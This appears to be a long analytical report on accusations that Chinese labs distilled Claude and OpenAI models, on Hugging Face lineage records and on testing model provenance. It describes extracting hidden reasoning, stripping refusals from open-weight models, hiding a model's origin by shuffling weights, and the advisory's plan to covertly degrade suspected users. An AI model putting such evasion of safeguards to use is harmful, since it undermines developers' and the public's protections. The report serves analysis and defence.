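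OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt in July to extract hidden reasoning from the company's models and blames people linked to Moonshot for the core of it. In October The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. That claim rests on anonymous sources, and IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* calls it unverified.

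The accused companies have said little. None of the three that Anthropic named in February had replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Alibaba did not immediately answer press questions in September, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

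The Chinese government has said more. ITPro reports that its commerce ministry denied the agencies' allegations and replied that the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models". China also threatened "countermeasures" if Washington used the allegations to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The ministry's counter-claim has at least one example, since Thinking Machines trained Inkling partly on data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, so Thinking Machines could run it without a Moonshot account.

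### Whether the companies sent the requests

Anthropic runs Claude and can see its traffic, so it is well placed to know that somebody sent these requests. In February Anthropic said it had tied each campaign to a company with high confidence, using network addresses, details attached to the requests, and reports from other firms that saw the same users. It said that it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, that details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, and that MiniMax's activity matched the timing of its public product plans.

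That is strong evidence for the traffic and fairly good evidence for who was behind it. But the post describes these records without reproducing them, and every figure in the table comes from the accuser. Outsiders also can't reconcile the figures. In June Anthropic linked almost 25,000 accounts to Alibaba, while CNA gives more than 3,500 accounts for the September count of exchanges, which was five times as large. The smaller number may refer only to the accounts in use at the peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If so, each account sent about 860 exchanges that day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. A person wouldn't type at that rate all day, but a coding agent could easily sustain it.

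OpenAI has published much less to support its attribution to Moonshot. It counted 16,000 suspicious requests from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company gave no technical evidence for the link to Moonshot and declined to say more "for security reasons". OpenAI hasn't said that all the activity was connected, and may not know.

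It is hard to tell how much independent confirmation the government advisory provides. The agencies list the models and skills they believe each company targeted, but they don't include the records behind the list. They may have secret intelligence that they can't publish, but they may also be repeating what American companies told them.

Some entries in the list are odd. The agencies name GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, more than six months after R1, so it can only have contributed to later updates. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI publishes that model's weights for anyone to use. They write that Moonshot took significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic reports only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models. Infobae describes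 Z.AI trying to extract Fable's cyber skills and giving up. If that is the one case, Anthropic's published cases don't support the claim about Kimi K3.

Some support comes from people other than the accusers. The Stack's *Stolen valor* reports that eight researchers at seven institutions suggested in a paper that Moonshot may have obtained hidden reasoning from American models. They also implicated Z.AI's GLM-5.2.

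A company can also query Claude for reasons other than distillation. Infobae reports that Alibaba used Claude to build training infrastructure and research model designs, and the three agencies report that MiniMax used Anthropic's coding tool for ordinary software work. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. Anthropic says they trained on those answers, but a company might forward requests just to give customers better service. Forwarding would also help explain how DeepSeek's count rose from 150,000 to 12.1 million.

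Anthropic says Moonshot relayed nearly 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days. If so, anyone who tested Kimi's abilities or refusals through Moonshot's own service in that period may have been testing Claude part of the time, which matters to people who rely on those tests. Testers can avoid this problem by downloading Kimi's weights and running the model independently.

### Whether they trained on the answers

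Anthropic can't see what a customer does with Claude's answers, so it has to infer distillation, partly from what the companies asked for. DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers step by step, which has little use except as training data. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against set criteria. This fits the grading method of distillation that Hong and colleagues used with GPT-5.2, but developers also use other companies' models as graders just to test their own.

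Anthropic's strongest case is against MiniMax, whose activity it noticed before MiniMax released the model it was training. The requests concentrated on coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A company that only wanted to compare its model with Claude would also switch quickly to the newest version, but it wouldn't need 13 million exchanges, since running a 10,000-question test a hundred times takes only 1 million.

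The case against Alibaba is similar. According to Infobae, its requests carried a standing instruction to write out Claude's reasoning, and Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to fine-tune Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The circumstantial evidence against both companies is good. The evidence for OpenAI's claim about Moonshot is weaker. Tom's Hardware notes that the attempts to extract reasoning were "not necessarily successful", and most of them came late in July, when Moonshot was already answering questions about Kimi K3, so they probably contributed little to that model.

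A company can also train on Claude's answers without sending Claude a request. SenseTime bought records of Claude conversations from data suppliers, according to unwire.hk. In such cases, account records can't show which company did the training. The original customer may have had an ordinary account, and the buyer may know very little about how the supplier got the text.

The accused companies' training records would settle whether they distilled frontier models, but none of the accusers has published any. Without those records, similar answers from two models aren't enough to prove distillation, as IBTimes UK points out, because one model's phrasing can reach another in other ways.

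### What the counts come to in tokens

Developers usually report the size of their training data in tokens, which makes it hard to compare with a number of exchanges. The last column is based on an assumed 2,000 tokens of Claude's writing per exchange, or about 1,500 words. It compares the total with the 15 trillion tokens on which Developer A trained its model.

| Alleged campaign | Exchanges | Tokens | Share of A's pre-training data |
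|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February post | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 0.002% |
| Moonshot, February post | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | 0.05% |
| MiniMax, February post | 13 million | 26 billion | 0.17% |
| Alibaba, September report | 151 million | 302 billion | 2% |

The result depends heavily on the assumed number of tokens per exchange. At 500, Alibaba's total would be 0.5% of A's data, and at 10,000 it would be 10%. The agencies' phrase "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" suggests a number nearer 1,000.

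These amounts are small next to pre-training data, but distillers mostly use a teacher's answers for fine-tuning, which needs much less data. DeepSeek trained its six R1 students on 800,000 samples. If each exchange gives one sample, MiniMax collected 16 times as many and Alibaba nearly 190 times as many. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges would give less than a fifth as many, but still two and a half times the 59,000 examples from which Muennighoff and colleagues picked the 1,000 for s1.

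The comparison changes for agents, because one task takes many exchanges. At 50 exchanges per task, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would give 3,000 complete records. Kopiczko and colleagues used about that many to raise a small model's score for repairing software from 3% to 28%. MiniMax's 13 million would give 260,000 records, somewhat more than the *Open-SWE-Traces* collection contains.

So even the smallest of these campaigns was large enough to teach a model something. But the experiments used student models with at most 70 billion parameters, and most of them began with low scores. The companies in the table already had some of the best open models in the world, and nobody has published how much such a model gains from the same data.

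DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, which the agencies call misleading because it leaves out the data that DeepSeek got by distillation. DeepSeek's technical report limits the figure to the final training run and expressly excludes earlier research, including research on data. The token counts also suggest that buying the answers would have added little. At an assumed $25 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens cost $250,000, which is less than 5% of $5.6 million. The agencies have a stronger point if they mean what it would have cost DeepSeek to produce data of the same quality itself.

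### How much the answers added

The three agencies make the strongest claim, that distillation is "the critical core" of the companies' development. They infer this from the size and sophistication of the campaigns, but the effort a company puts into collecting data doesn't show how much the data helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) similarly notes that Anthropic's figures count campaigns against Claude and don't measure how important distillation is to Chinese AI.

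The direct way to find out would be to train the same model twice, once with Claude's answers and once without, and compare the two versions. Only the accused companies could do that, and they have no reason to publish the results.

DeepSeek has the best-documented alternative explanation. *DeepSeek-R1* describes training the company's V3 base model by reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of reasoning to copy, which raised its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems from 15.6% to 71%. Other groups have since used similar methods successfully, so the explanation doesn't depend only on DeepSeek's own account.

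Nature published a peer-reviewed version of that paper in September 2025. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 hadn't been trained by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the base model was trained on web text, which by then included a good deal of text generated by other companies' models. Like Anthropic's counts, this statement comes from an interested party. It also concerns R1, so it doesn't address accusations about what DeepSeek did in 2026.

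The web alone could supply a lot of another model's writing. If 0.1% of A's pre-training data came from chatbots, that would be 15 billion tokens, fifty times DeepSeek's total in the February row. Most of it would be scattered short answers, which are much less useful than millions of worked solutions to chosen problems. But a developer can pick up some of Claude's or ChatGPT's habits this way without opening an account.

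People often cite the small gap between Chinese and American models as a sign of copying. Chinese models have been about seven months behind on average since 2023, according to Just Security. It also cites an estimate that the US controls about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing and China 14%, and reports the Brookings Institution's view that distillation may partly explain how Chinese developers get so close with so much less computing.

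"May partly" is about as far as a short lag can take the argument. A follower also benefits from published research, from other developers' open weights, and from knowing that a result is possible before spending money on it. Any of these could produce a lag of seven months. The average also begins in 2023, while the agencies date the campaigns from late 2024 at the earliest. If distillation were the main cause, the lag should have shrunk after that, and an average over the whole period can't show whether it did. (Nor is the lag of Chinese models the same as the lag of open-weight models, since some Chinese models are closed and some open ones are American.)

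Anthropic's new safeguards, which by its early estimate have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, according to IBTimes UK, might allow a better test. If Claude's answers were as important as the agencies believe, the affected companies should soon fall further behind, especially in coding and tool use. But anonymous sources in the same article say that DeepSeek and Moonshot switched to OpenAI's models. If they did, their progress might continue, and it would be weak evidence about how much Claude's answers had mattered.

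The evidence on how much distillation added is still weak. Distillation very probably improved the skills the companies targeted, since it does so in experiments, but no published evidence shows that it accounts for most of what these models can do.

### Whether the models lack safeguards

The claim that illicitly distilled models lack safeguards is the part of the accusation that matters most for public safety, and it has the least evidence. In February Anthropic stated flatly that these models lack necessary safeguards, then wrote a few sentences later that they are "unlikely to retain" them. The second version is more defensible, because experiments show that refusals often weaken in distilled models, but by amounts that vary widely between student models.

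Even if Kimi or Qwen refuses too few requests, that wouldn't show that distillation was the cause. Safety training is separate, and each developer can do it well, badly or not at all, whatever data it used to teach the model to code. Anthropic's own account includes an example of a developer adding restrictions. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek asked Claude for harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as questions about dissidents, and thinks the purpose was to train DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

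This is also the easiest part to check, because many of the accused companies' models are open-weight. Anthropic could download one, give it and Claude the same harmful requests, and publish the results. To find out what distillation contributed, it would ideally compare versions of the same model family from before and after the alleged campaign. Anthropic could run both tests without cooperation from Alibaba or Moonshot.

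Anthropic adds that the danger multiplies if a distilled model's developer publishes the weights. That is true of dangerous abilities, which then spread beyond anyone's control, but less true of missing safeguards, because a modifier can remove safeguards from an open-weight model anyway.

### Hypocrisy and commercial interests

Many people mocked Anthropic's February post. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, recalls that in September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading books from pirate libraries for training. The settlement came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. Anthropic has also faced a separate case over collecting text from Reddit. Computer Weekly makes the same charge against American developers generally, since many people have accused them of training on data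 without permission.

The charge is a fair comment on the companies' moral position, but it has no bearing on whether Anthropic counted the exchanges correctly. The two practices also differ. The account holders had presumably accepted Anthropic's terms, whereas the authors had no contract with the company. On the other hand, Anthropic can close accounts, and has closed thousands, while an author can't stop a company from reading a pirated copy.

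Both sides have a lot of money at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, and the accused companies offer rather similar ones free or cheaply. Tom's Hardware observes that American developers have invested hundreds of billions of dollars and don't want a competitor to extract the results and give them away. DeepSeek and Moonshot have reputations for doing good research cheaply, which proof of copying would damage.

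Anthropic also has a policy to defend. It supports US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and rapid Chinese progress looks like evidence that these restrictions don't work. Anthropic answers that the restrictions are still worthwhile because the progress depends in significant part on American models, and distilling them at scale itself requires advanced chips. The claim about chips is doubtful for fine-tuning. Anthropic's own chips generate the answers, and the computing needed to train on them is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. Training on Alibaba's 302 billion tokens would therefore take about 2% of the computing used to pre-train the same model on 15 trillion. The claim is stronger for reinforcement learning, where the student model has to generate huge numbers of answers of its own.

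### What the US government recommends

The September advisory asks American developers to detect suspicious use, share what they find with each other, and subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists changes such as limiting how deeply the model reasons or quietly moving a suspect to a weaker model. The agencies say developers needn't tell the people affected.

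This could harm honest customers. Suppose a hospital group runs a closed model day and night to summarise patient records, using a few accounts and almost identical instructions. Constant use is one of the agencies' warning signs, and Anthropic looks for highly repetitive requests. If the developer wrongly suspects the group of distillation and switches it to a weaker model, the group's own tests will no longer apply to the model it is using, and nobody will have told it to test again. The developer could avoid this by suspending the account instead, or by asking the customer what it is doing.

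## What model hubs record and remove

Evidence of distillation is mostly in private account records. Fine-tuning and merging are easier to trace, because modifiers often publish their models on a hub, where each model gets its own page. If Developer C uploads its merged model to Hugging Face, C will write nearly everything on the page, and Hugging Face will check little of it.

### What C fills in

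The text on the page comes from a file called the model card. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* says a card should describe the model, its intended uses and limitations, how the developer trained it and on what data, and its evaluation results. But Hugging Face's *Building a model card* says cards "are not a requirement when publishing models", so C can leave out any of this or upload no card at all.

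A card can begin with a few labelled fields that software can read. C's might be:

```yaml
license: apache-2.0
base_model:
- developer-b/clinic-model
- another-developer/legal-model
```

The base-model field lists the new model's parents. Hugging Face infers whether the model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantised copy, and C can set this by hand if the guess is wrong. The site uses these links to build a family tree, so a visitor can go from A's page to B's, and from there to C's merge. Hugging Face suggests putting quantised copies in a separate repository (a folder of files with its own page), linked through the same field, with a note on any difference in performance.

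The tree shows only the parents that uploaders declare. If C leaves the field empty, its merge looks like a new model. If B left it empty, C's model is connected to B's but not to A's. (Tests on the weights can sometimes reveal an undeclared parent, but someone has to run them.)

Even an entry filled in honestly is incomplete. It identifies the repository but not which version of the files C used, so if B later replaces its weights, C's page will link to a model that C never merged. B can use another field to link its old model's page to a newer version, but that won't change C's page. The label "fine-tune" covers training on anything from B's billion tokens to several trillion, so it doesn't help anyone apply the Commission's one-third rule.

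Distillation has no separate label. If D fine-tuned an open-weight model on the answers it bought, D can truthfully name that model as the base without mentioning the closed teacher. If D trained its model from scratch, the model appears in the tree without a parent.

*Model Tree*, from the smaller Chinese hub OpenCSG, describes a tree with the same branches as Hugging Face's for fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantised copies. OpenCSG's *Model Cards* also recommends a similar card.

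### What Hugging Face checks

| Part of the process | Who supplies or runs it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | C, voluntarily | Tell readers what C chose to write |
| Base-model field | C | Link the merge to the parents C names |
| Licence field | C | Display the terms C selected |
| Access gate | C, if it wants one | Keep out people who won't log in and accept C's conditions |
| Malware scan | Protect AI, a security company | Find malicious code in the files |
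| Content policy | Hugging Face | Justify removing a model or suspending an account |

None of these is a test of how the model behaves. The most automatic is the scan for hidden programs, which can run when someone opens a model file. eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, explains that users can see the scan's results before downloading. A model with clean files would pass even if it writes malware for anyone who asks, because the scan doesn't check the model's answers.

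A gate applies to only one repository, so if A gated its model, C could still publish the merge without a gate, unless A's licence forbids it.

The content policy mainly covers particular kinds of material. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* says the company built it around consent, including consent to how people's identities are represented. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* lists bans on sexual content involving minors, non-consensual sexual content, other people's private information and infringements of intellectual property. A text model that has merely stopped refusing harmful requests doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

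The closest thing to a safety requirement came from Australia. In November 2025 eSafety (2025) announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns about compliance. Account holders must now take steps to minimise the risk that people will use their models to produce child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* describes this as a duty to act before uploading. C could meet it by testing the merge, but other steps might be enough, so in practice C can publish the model without testing it. The duty also doesn't cover wrong doses or help with hacking.

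### What the records show across the hub

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg used these records to study 1.86 million models. The family tree of one IBM Granite model, for example, contains 147 models over five generations. The base model has 18 direct children, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantised copies. Only two of the 18 have children of their own. Some lines of descent elsewhere on the site run to nearly 40 generations.

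Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67% of all models, and half of the cards had fewer than about 240 words. Nearly all models with a declared parent or child had a card, but the base-model field, where the parent is declared, is itself part of the card. A derivative uploaded without a card therefore has no parent declared this way, and would probably be counted as a model with no family.

Derivatives also tend to have less documentation than their parents. On average, a parent's card is about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards that contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". A short card can be adequate, since B can refer readers to A's page for the basic design, but A's page won't cover what B trained on or whether B's model still refuses the requests that A's model refused.

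In 15% of 320,065 parent-child links, or about 48,000 cases, the child model had a different licence from its parent. Most of these changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, bans some uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to pass on the agreement too. Yet when Gemma's descendants change licence, they most often switch to Apache or MIT, which have no such conditions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the preference for openness outweighs the fear of enforcement. C may not have the right to relax A's terms, but someone who downloads C's merge will probably read only the licence on C's page.

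Quantised copies are very numerous, but *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that they received only 4% of downloads. Fine-tuned models received 21%, and models with further pre-training 16%. Models that had gone through two or more rounds of modification received 7%. The study also found that models under licences with rules on acceptable use were gaining share of downloads from models under licences without them. This is compatible with the drift that Laufer and colleagues saw, because popular base models can have strict licences while many of their less popular descendants have loose ones.

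### Models advertised as having no safeguards

Some uploaders remove a model's refusals on purpose and say so in its name or description, which makes their models fairly easy to count. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of such models in cybercrime, found 11,598 among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. The number of new ones per month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The models averaged 15,461 downloads each, though a few popular ones could account for much of that average.

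The same study reports that Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of these models as breaking its content policy, but this seems to be a misreading. The study counted pages with a "not for all audiences" label, which Hugging Face's documentation describes as a tag that uploaders can add themselves. The figure probably shows how often uploaders chose to warn visitors, who can click past the warning.

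A newer count, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The researchers searched Hugging Face for telltale words in English, Chinese and Japanese, then had GPT-5 sort the 17,727 results. It rejected 30% as irrelevant and classified the rest as follows:

| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original models with safeguards removed | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of such models | 8,164 |
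| Merges | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |
| Total | 12,360 |

These figures are approximate because nobody checked GPT-5's decisions against human judgement, and the same weights can appear in several repositories. The total is well under 1% of what the site hosts. The count leaves out models like B's, whose refusals may have weakened by accident, because B has nothing to advertise.

Uploaders published about 89 original models a month until November 2025, when a free program reduced the work to a single command. Over the next four and a half months, they published about 338 a month. These models don't always perform as advertised. 10a Labs cite a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests and refused about a quarter.

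10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that were built on these models. It classed a quarter as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. It classed the rest as ambiguous because their functions could be harmless or harmful. These numbers describe what people have published, so they are weak evidence of how much damage anyone has done.

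A merged model can inherit a failure to refuse from one parent, so C should use the records to look up the legal model's ancestors before merging it. If one of them is advertised as never refusing, C has good reason to test the merged model or choose another parent.

### The hub's legal position

Under the European Commission's reading of the AI Act, hosting C's merge doesn't make Hugging Face its provider. C probably isn't its provider either, so the Act may not require anyone to assess the merge.

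Other laws do apply to hosts, including the EU's Digital Services Act. Under that act, a host is generally not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, but has to act once it learns of it. This rule is easier to apply to a photograph than to a set of weights. A moderator can look at a photograph and decide whether it is illegal, but the same weights might draft a contract for one user and a fraudulent email for another.

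Hugging Face's position is harder to defend when it also runs the model. Its Spaces feature lets people use a model in a web browser without downloading it. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics tested popular image-editing Spaces in July and set up some of its own to see what people asked for. Of the requests these received, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person.

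Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Hugging Face about these findings in a letter that the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published. Seven of nine highly ranked Spaces had produced a fake nude from a simple request. In a separate review of nearly 500 Spaces, only 3% showed any sign of checking their outputs, and none checked what users asked for. Hassan asked whether Hugging Face, the person running the Space or the model's developer is responsible for preventing misuse. She also asked the company to explain its reported claim that filtering requests or outputs across the whole platform isn't technically possible. The 3% of Spaces with signs of output checks show that individual operators can check outputs, but a filter that suits one image editor might not work for every kind of application.

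*Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, referred the matter to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom. All these complaints concern images. A hospital that received dangerous advice from C's merge would have a much weaker case against the hub, because no comparable ban applies to the text model.

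### Whether hubs could check more

A hub is the only place where anyone can see A's model, B's version, C's merge and the copies of all three side by side. eSafety compares hubs to app stores, as gatekeepers for the distribution of powerful models. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), a study of how companies' choices affect misuse, gives some support for this view. It found that sexual AI videos online come disproportionately from a few models, whose variants spread largely through a few platforms. 10a Labs found similar concentration among text models. More than 1,000 accounts had removed safeguards from models, but three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies that people can run on ordinary computers.

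The usual reply is that there are too many models to check. The site had more than 3 million by September 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. It had 1.86 million when Laufer and colleagues took their snapshot a little over a year earlier, so it has been gaining around 3,000 a day. People can't review that many by hand, but a simple automatic test might be affordable. Putting 200 harmful requests to a model with 8 billion parameters, at 300 tokens per answer, takes about 10^15 FLOP:

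$$2 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (200 \times 300) \approx 10^{15}$$

A modern chip running at a tenth of its peak speed could do this in roughly ten seconds. If every new upload were a model of this size, testing a day's uploads would take one chip about eight hours. Larger models would need more computing, but that seems a smaller obstacle than getting thousands of differently built models to run and scoring their output without mistaking gibberish for dangerous answers.

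If a hub removed every model with a low refusal rate, it would remove many ordinary research models along with the stripped ones, because models that have had only pre-training were never taught to refuse. Safety researchers also need stripped models to find out what an attacker could do. The hub could avoid most of this problem by publishing the score on the model's page instead. A clinic could then see that C's merge refuses less than A's model, and researchers could still download either. A good score might give false reassurance, though, because the test's 200 harmful requests don't measure whether a model gives safe medical advice.

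The objection that banned models will move to other hubs is stronger, because it has happened. In May 2025 Civitai, a hub for image models, banned models that generate likenesses of real people, under pressure from payment companies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organised on Discord to download the banned models and upload them to Hugging Face. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 also disappeared from Hugging Face in 2024, but IEEE Spectrum found it still on Civitai with hundreds of derivatives. Civitai would remove it only if there was evidence of misuse.

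Moving a model to another site may still reduce its use. 10a Labs found that new applications increased as stripped models became easier to install, several months before the number of such models surged. Of the applications it found, 43% mentioned Ollama, a service that can install a model with one command, and 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. The timing doesn't prove the cause, but it suggests that a model gets less use on an obscure site than on a convenient one.

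### Removals and disputes

Hugging Face can remove a model or suspend its uploader, and ConductAtlas records that the site's policy also allows a milder step called "unranking". According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, a user reports a repository by picking a reason and writing a description, and the site then opens a public discussion. A public discussion works well for a wrong licence but poorly for someone reporting a model that makes fake nudes of them, and Hassan asked what process such a person should use.

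Enforcement has been patchy. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models made to produce pornographic images of female celebrities. Their file names stated that purpose, so Hugging Face could have seen that they broke its policy without testing them. An earlier dispute concerned political bias. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reported that the site had removed models that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice but kept similar ones of Joe Biden. The article appeared a few weeks after Hugging Face confirmed that China had blocked the site.

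It can also be unclear who removed a model. Hugging Face told IEEE Spectrum that it hadn't taken down Stable Diffusion 1.5 and referred questions to the company Runway, which didn't answer. Someone who had built on that model couldn't tell from the missing page whether the developer had found a fault.

Removing one account doesn't remove the copies that others have made. One of the three largest redistributors of stripped models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had finished collecting data. It had published 936 compressed copies, and 10a Labs says these survive elsewhere, without giving a number. The hub can find related models on its own site if uploaders name the parent of every copy, but those who expect removals have an obvious reason not to.

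On 3 September 2026 NVIDIA announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, promised continued support for open models "from every model builder" and said that users wouldn't need NVIDIA's chips. The agreement doesn't in itself change what C has to do before uploading, and Huang's promises don't settle how NVIDIA would treat stripped models or missing records.

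The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) expects antitrust authorities in the US and Europe to examine the deal, and notes that NVIDIA already has more than half the market for GPUs, the chips that run AI models. It adds that rival chipmakers may become less willing to rely on Hugging Face. Moderation could raise a similar conflict of interest because NVIDIA also publishes the Nemotron models. A competitor whose derivatives disappeared from search results might suspect a commercial motive. If Hugging Face published each removal with the rule it had applied, it could answer that suspicion more easily and also help anyone who had already built on the missing model.

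## Testing where a model came from

If Developer C leaves the base-model field on its Hugging Face page empty or names the wrong parent, anyone who wants to know where the merged model came from has to work it out from the model itself. Researchers have tried comparing two models' weights, comparing their answers, and looking for patterns in a student model's output that come from its teacher model.

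Most of these tests start by assuming that the two models are unrelated (the null hypothesis). They then calculate a p-value, the probability of a resemblance at least as strong as the one observed if the models were unrelated. Each test defines "unrelated" differently, so a model can pass one and fail another.

### Comparing weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models started from separate sets of random weights, as models trained from scratch do. The tester needs both models' weights but no training records.

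The test works because the units inside a network have no natural order, which is also why unrelated models merge badly. A program takes the same layer from both models and pairs each unit in one with the most similar unit in the other. If one model is a fine-tune of the other, most units pair with the unit in the same position. If the models started separately, the pairs come out in random order. Five units have 120 possible orders, so a perfect match would happen by chance once in 120 times, a p-value of about 0.008. Real layers have thousands of units, and the test combines the results from all the layers, so the p-values for related models can be extremely small.

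Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 public models with the same design as Llama-7B. The test correctly identified all 69 related pairs, typically with p-values too small for the computer to store (below about 10^-307). One of the models, Llemma, had received 750 billion tokens of further training over two rounds, equal to 37.5% of the tokens used to train Llama 2. That is above the Commission's one-third threshold, but the test still detected that Llemma came from Llama 2. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, came from Llama 2.

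A simple measure of similarity did much worse. CodeLlama is a fine-tune of Llama 2, but its next-token predictions were less similar to Llama 2's than were those of the first Llama, which Meta had trained separately.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its units without changing its behavior, but the pairs of units then no longer come out in order. Zhu and colleagues built a second test to handle this, using two sets of weights from each unit. They believe that nobody can shuffle one set without shuffling the other the same way, so the test pairs up the units once with each set and checks whether the results agree. It also works on models with different designs. They tried to fool it by retraining individual layers from scratch, and it still found the connection. The test's p-values have no mathematical guarantee, but they were as expected on the 141 pairs of unrelated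 models.

Neither version of the test can distinguish a parent model from a sibling. If B's clinic model and the legal model both come from A's model, the test will link them to each other as well as to A's. The test doesn't count a distilled model as related to its teacher, because a student trained from scratch has its own random starting weights.

### Comparing answers

With a closed model, outsiders can compare only its output. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the same random prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and several unrelated "control" models. They record the first token each model writes and count how often the suspect's token matches that of each other model. The null hypothesis is that the suspect matches the possible parent no more often than it matches a control.

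Suppose B sells access to its clinic model and claims to have trained it from scratch. In this invented example, B's model agrees with A's on 42% of prompts and with the closest of three controls on 35%. A standard test for comparing two rates divides the difference by the amount of chance variation to expect. With $T$ prompts and an average rate of 0.385, that gives

$$z = \frac{0.42 - 0.35}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.385 \times 0.615 \,/\, T}}.$$

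With 100 prompts, $z$ is about 1.0 and the p-value is 0.15. With 1,000 prompts, $z$ is 3.2 and the p-value is 0.0006.

| Control model | Agreement with B's model | p-value, 100 prompts | p-value, 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control 1 | 24% | 0.003 | Below 10^-16 |
| Control 2 | 31% | 0.053 | 0.0000002 |
| Control 3 | 35% | 0.15 | 0.0006 |

A tester who makes three comparisons has three chances of a false alarm, so the method sets stricter limits. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2, and the largest below 0.05. With 1,000 prompts, all three p-values for B's model are below their limits, and the tester concludes that it comes from A's. With 100 prompts and the same agreement rates, the evidence is too weak to support that conclusion.

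Nikolić and colleagues tried the method on over 600 models from Hugging Face, with up to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, it found 80% to 90% of the derivatives, and 90% to 95% of the models it flagged were derivatives. In the larger of two collections, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised the share of derivatives found from 56% to 77% but lowered the share of correct flags from 95% to 92%. A small p-value is evidence against chance, but two medical models might agree unusually often because their developers used similar data, and a test with more prompts will detect that too.

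The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls picked at random from the larger collection, fewer than 10% of the accusations were correct. Most models in that collection (383 of 531) were derivatives, so a larger share of the method's accusations would probably be false where derivatives are rarer.

Nikolić and colleagues expect heavy fine-tuning to weaken the signal and assume that whoever modified the model isn't trying to avoid detection. *Stemma* (2026), a newer test, makes the same assumption. It needs only text from the suspect model, but the tester must have the possible parent's scores for every next token, so it suits a developer looking for copies of its own model.

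### Marks that a teacher leaves in a student

A company that sells a model's answers can put a statistical mark in them. In the best-known scheme, a secret key and the last few tokens of the text determine which half of the vocabulary is "green" for the next token. The company makes its model slightly more likely to pick green tokens. Readers don't notice, but a student model trained on enough of this text learns the same preference.

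Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, designed a version that students learn more easily. It concentrates on tokens that a stand-in student already considers likely, because training on those should move the real student's preferences most. The null hypothesis is that the student's choices have nothing to do with the key, in which case about half its tokens will be green. If the tester checks $n$ different contexts and finds a green share of $g$, the p-value is at most

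$$p = e^{-2n(g - 0.5)^2}.$$

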